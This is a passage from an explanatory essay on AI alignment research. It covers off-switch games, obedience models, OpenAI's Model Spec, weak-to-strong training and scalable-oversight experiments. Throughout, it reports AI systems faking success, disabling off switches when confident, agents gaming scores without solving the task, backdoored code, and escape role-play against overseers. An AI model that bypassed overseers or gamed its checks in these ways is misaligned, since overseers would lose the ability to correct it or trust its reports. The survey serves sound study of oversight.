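An AI doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as its goal. Byrnes notes that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they foresee that it would change what they want. The drug would strongly reward their brains, but they care about other things. An AI that came to care about people before it could manipulate them might refuse to fake their happiness for the same reason.

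Human writing is one possible source of that care. Byrnes accepts that kindness in today's language models is usually more than an act, because they take most of their habits from human text, but he is warning about systems that learn mainly by trial and error. A commenter on a later post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), goes further and argues that much of human morality is learned from culture, so a model could learn it too.

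Better checks can also make faking less worthwhile. Suppose honest help earns an AI 8 points, while faking the signs of success earns 10 if nobody notices and nothing if someone does. Faking scores higher on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in five. People can raise that chance by waiting to see how things turn out before giving the reward. In the comments on his first post, Byrnes agrees that this could work for a goal such as earning money, where the owner can check the bank account. He expects it to fail once an AI can seize control of the reward, and he doubts it would work for research on AI safety, where experts can be persuaded by bad arguments.

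The o3 results count against relying on care learned from text. That model had also learned from human writing, yet it followed the grader more as training continued. But the run included no safety training, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers taught a model to care about people at the same time.

In his later post, Byrnes considers protecting good motives by limiting how much new rewards can change them. He thinks human compassion works partly this way. People learn it in the company of others, and they don't unlearn it when they could gain by harming someone far away. But an AI with fixed motives might misapply them in situations unlike any it had learned from, and new rewards would no longer correct it.

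Some of the systems that worry Byrnes most would also lack any care learned from human writing. Silver's new company trains its agents by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

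## Instructing an AI that knows more than its overseer

Once an AI is at work, people steer it mainly by telling it what to do and by stopping it when it goes wrong. An AI much more capable than its overseer could probably ignore the instructions and resist being stopped. Even if it cared about people, as Hinton hopes, it might decide that it knew what was good for them better than they did. It would need a reason to listen to an overseer who knows less.

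### Why a helpful AI would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for such a reason in a game between an AI and a human. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind, and it can bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch, and take the action at once. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

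If the human always judges correctly, the AI never loses by waiting. The human will allow a good action and stop a bad one, which also serves the AI's goal. Waiting is strictly better whenever the AI has any doubt, however slight, about whether the action is good.

Real overseers make mistakes, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and the human misjudges it with probability *e*. Acting alone is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the AI waits, a good action goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, so waiting is worth the difference, *p* − *e*. Waiting is therefore better than acting only if

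*e* < 1 − *p*.

The right-hand side is the chance that the AI would be wrong if it acted alone. So in this example, an AI that leans towards acting will defer only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it does.

| AI's confidence that the action is good (*p*) | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate the AI will tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
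| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1% |

As the AI learns more, it has less reason to listen, even though its goal is still to help. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A sufficiently capable AI might see adults as similarly unfit to switch it off.

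The AI has more reason to wait when a mistake would be very harmful. If a bad action did ten times as much harm as a good one did good, an AI that was 95 per cent confident would defer to a human who erred up to 34 per cent of the time. People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for fallible humans, the chance that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a more error-prone human. With *β* = 1, the human wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1 per cent of the time.

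Developers could also make an AI defer more by making it less sure of itself. But an AI that doubts itself more than the evidence warrants is less useful, and in the paper's calculations the loss is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the AI can learn about the human's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and decide for itself.

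*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the AI a signal about what they prefer. When the human is fallible, the AI leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

### What obedience costs

An AI that always does as it is told can't do better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an AI with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the second AI has a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and better unless the person's orders are always the best ones.

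The second AI becomes less obedient as it learns. In the simulations, it eventually followed only the orders that were best for the person. An error-prone person has the most to gain from such an AI in the long run, but their orders are poorer evidence of what they want, so the AI takes longer to learn it.

These advantages can disappear if the AI's model of the person leaves something out. Suppose an AI that books flights assumes its user cares only about price and speed. The user asks for a slower, more expensive flight because the faster, cheaper one has a stopover in a country where they might be arrested. The requested flight is worse however the AI weighs price against speed, so the AI treats the request as a mistake and books the other flight.

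In the simulations, an AI that left out relevant considerations obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. An AI that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the fully obedient one. Giving an AI too many possible explanations for an order is therefore safer than giving it too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for an AI to notice that its model of a person's preferences is incomplete. It is easy to find preferences that fit a single order, so an AI that looks for the best fit should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. During a trial period, the AI obeys every order and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably incomplete, and it continues to obey. This worked well in simulations with a trial of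 ten orders, but the check can miss a wrong model that happens to fit the orders.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may do best to bypass even a human who always reasons well.

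In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
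| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, because the older code does little harm on the wrong computer.

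If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would always choose correctly, and the average would rise to 2. The average would also be 2 if the person told the AI which version the computer ran and the AI then decided alone. Better communication prevents mistakes in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether the person or the AI is in charge.

More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less under the best strategy. Giving the AI less information or letting the two exchange a few messages can have the same effect.

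An AI with private information may also need to signal to its overseer, which reverses the usual roles. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is giving way, so the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She knows only that such a move is dangerous 30 per cent of the time, and that it is worth −840 on average when dangerous and +430 when safe. Its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, so she would let it go ahead.

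The robot can ask the operator to review the move, at a cost of 100. But if she doesn't take the request as a warning, she will still approve the move. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. She would stop the move if she thought the chance of danger was above about 34 per cent, so even a slightly credible warning would be enough to make her stop it.

The robot and the operator want the same thing, and they fail only because they haven't established what a request means. They could agree in advance that a request means danger. In Tong's repeated version of the game, the operator can also learn the meaning from earlier requests or from what happened when the robot didn't ask. Communicating would be harder if their interests differed, because Crawford and Sobel's limits on free messages would then apply.

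### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the off-switch games, the AI defers only when it expects a better result from deferring. Developers can instead make deference a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate goals is enough to keep an AI correctable in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. These goals include telling the truth, keeping the off switch working and preferring actions that people can reverse.

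OpenAI combines both approaches in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, is built around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and show care for those their work affects. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. Its reason is that more capable models will meet situations their instructions don't cover, and will have to judge what people would want.

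This is close to Milli and colleagues' second AI, which treats orders as evidence. Such an AI needs instructions less as it learns more about people, so the Spec also sets limits that don't depend on how confident the model is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under a new section on human oversight, models should stay correctable, make mistakes and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

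The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and its models may behave differently. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the revised Spec similar to the old version in both philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

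An instruction is evidence of what the user wants only if it comes from the user. AI systems that carry out tasks also read web pages, emails and files, where outsiders can plant text that looks like an instruction. An AI that obeys whatever it reads can end up working for a stranger, as a reed warbler does when it feeds a cuckoo chick. But a suspicious AI will sometimes refuse its own user. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the AI flags 99 per cent of these but also 1 per cent of harmless documents. It will flag about 11 documents in every 1,000, ten of them harmless.

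### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

People also have to train AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study this by letting a weak AI stand in for the human teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on a weaker one's answers, mistakes included, and found that the student usually did better than its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

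This is possible because the student already has most of the ability it needs and has to learn only which task the teacher means. Success also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't find a rule that predicts them, so the correct rule still fits the marks best. If most come from approving wrong answers because they are long, the student can learn that long answers earn approval.

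Later work has identified other limits. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the student improves at first, then stalls at a level that depends on the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments in which too many examples from a weak teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. The student's preparation also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested learning from scarce or unreliable rewards and found that a small Llama model learned substantially only after training on worked reasoning rather than final answers alone.

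Several studies from 2026 report ways to get more from a weak teacher:

- *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the teacher's internal activity which of its answers are correct, and trains the student only on those. On tests of general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students did as well as with correct answers, and sometimes better. Nobody can read a human teacher's mind in this way.
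- *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) asks the teacher for criticism instead of answers or verdicts. This is often easier, much as someone who couldn't design a bridge might still notice that the plans leave out the footpath.
- *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on another. Ordinary weak teaching cost 1.15 points of accuracy compared with training on correct labels, and the best method cost only 0.23.

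The largest improvement came when AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much of the gap between teacher and student each method closed. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student would score 90 per cent after training on correct answers, a student that scores 75 per cent has closed half the gap. Two of the human researchers, who work with Anthropic, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for judging chatbot answers, and the best closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 per cent.

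This result probably overstates how well people could teach a superhuman AI. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see scores based on the correct answers, which human overseers wouldn't have. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the teacher. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

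### When the stronger system resists

The students in these experiments weren't trying to deceive their teachers. Engels, Baek and colleagues tested weaker AI overseers against stronger AI systems instructed to defeat them in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They measured the difference in ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In an ordinary contest, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91 per cent of the time.

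They also considered chains of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

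| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances fall further against stronger systems, but the task makes a large difference. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a working flaw, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest choosing oversight tasks that favour the overseer.

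The percentages may not apply outside these games. The systems were role-playing, and one actually trying to escape might behave differently. Also, the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code only had to get past automated tests, so they were often obvious to people.

### Would AI that helps people spread?

People can also influence AI by deciding which systems to keep. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a paper of November 2026, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this as natural selection. Their model makes five main assumptions:

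- AI systems belong to lineages, such as a family of models, which pass on their behaviour from one cycle of training and deployment to the next.
- A system in a lineage either helps people, which takes a share *c* of the resources it could use to multiply, or uses everything for itself.
- In each cycle there is a probability *q* of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in code that all its systems share.
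- After a failure, systems survive only if someone restores them. In the simplest case, only people can do this.
- People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is one half, they treat both alike.

Helping works like insurance, because a lineage grows more slowly in normal times but loses fewer systems in a failure. Suppose a fully selfish lineage switches a small fraction of its systems to helping. After a failure, each switched system raises the lineage's growth in proportion to (2*s* − 1) ÷ (1 − *s*). In normal times, each one costs it *c*. Switching increases long-run growth only if

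*q*(2*s* − 1) ÷ (1 − *s*) > (1 − *q*)*c*.

With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent penalty for helping, selection favours help only if people's accuracy, *s*, is above about 0.855, even though every lineage depends on people to recover. The table gives the share of helpful systems that selection favours with these figures.

| Accuracy with which people favour helpful systems (*s*) | Share of systems that help |
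|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% | 0 |

Even with perfect accuracy, only a fifth of the systems help, because failures are rare. People can get more systems to help by also rewarding helpful ones in normal times, for instance with more computing power. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a system's normal resources, selection favours help from every system when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough if helping takes 10 per cent of those resources.

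Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which an animal helps a relative if the benefit, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the cost. Here the accuracy of people's choices replaces relatedness. An AI shares no genes with its overseer, but in this model a lineage can still gain by helping people if they help the right systems in return.

Choosing which AI systems to support is hard, since people who reward flattery would support the wrong ones. Choosing carefully also takes effort, and because everyone may benefit from better AI, people may leave the work to others. Stricter punishment can backfire if people judge inaccurately, because AI lineages may gain more by appearing helpful or evading control than by helping.

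The model is a theory of what selection would favour, and its figures for *q* and *c* are illustrative. It leaves out much of what developers do deliberately, such as retraining an AI that has behaved badly. Its results depend heavily on AI continuing to need people. With the same figures, if a lineage could restore its own systems even a fifth as well as people could, selection would favour it giving no help, however accurately people chose.
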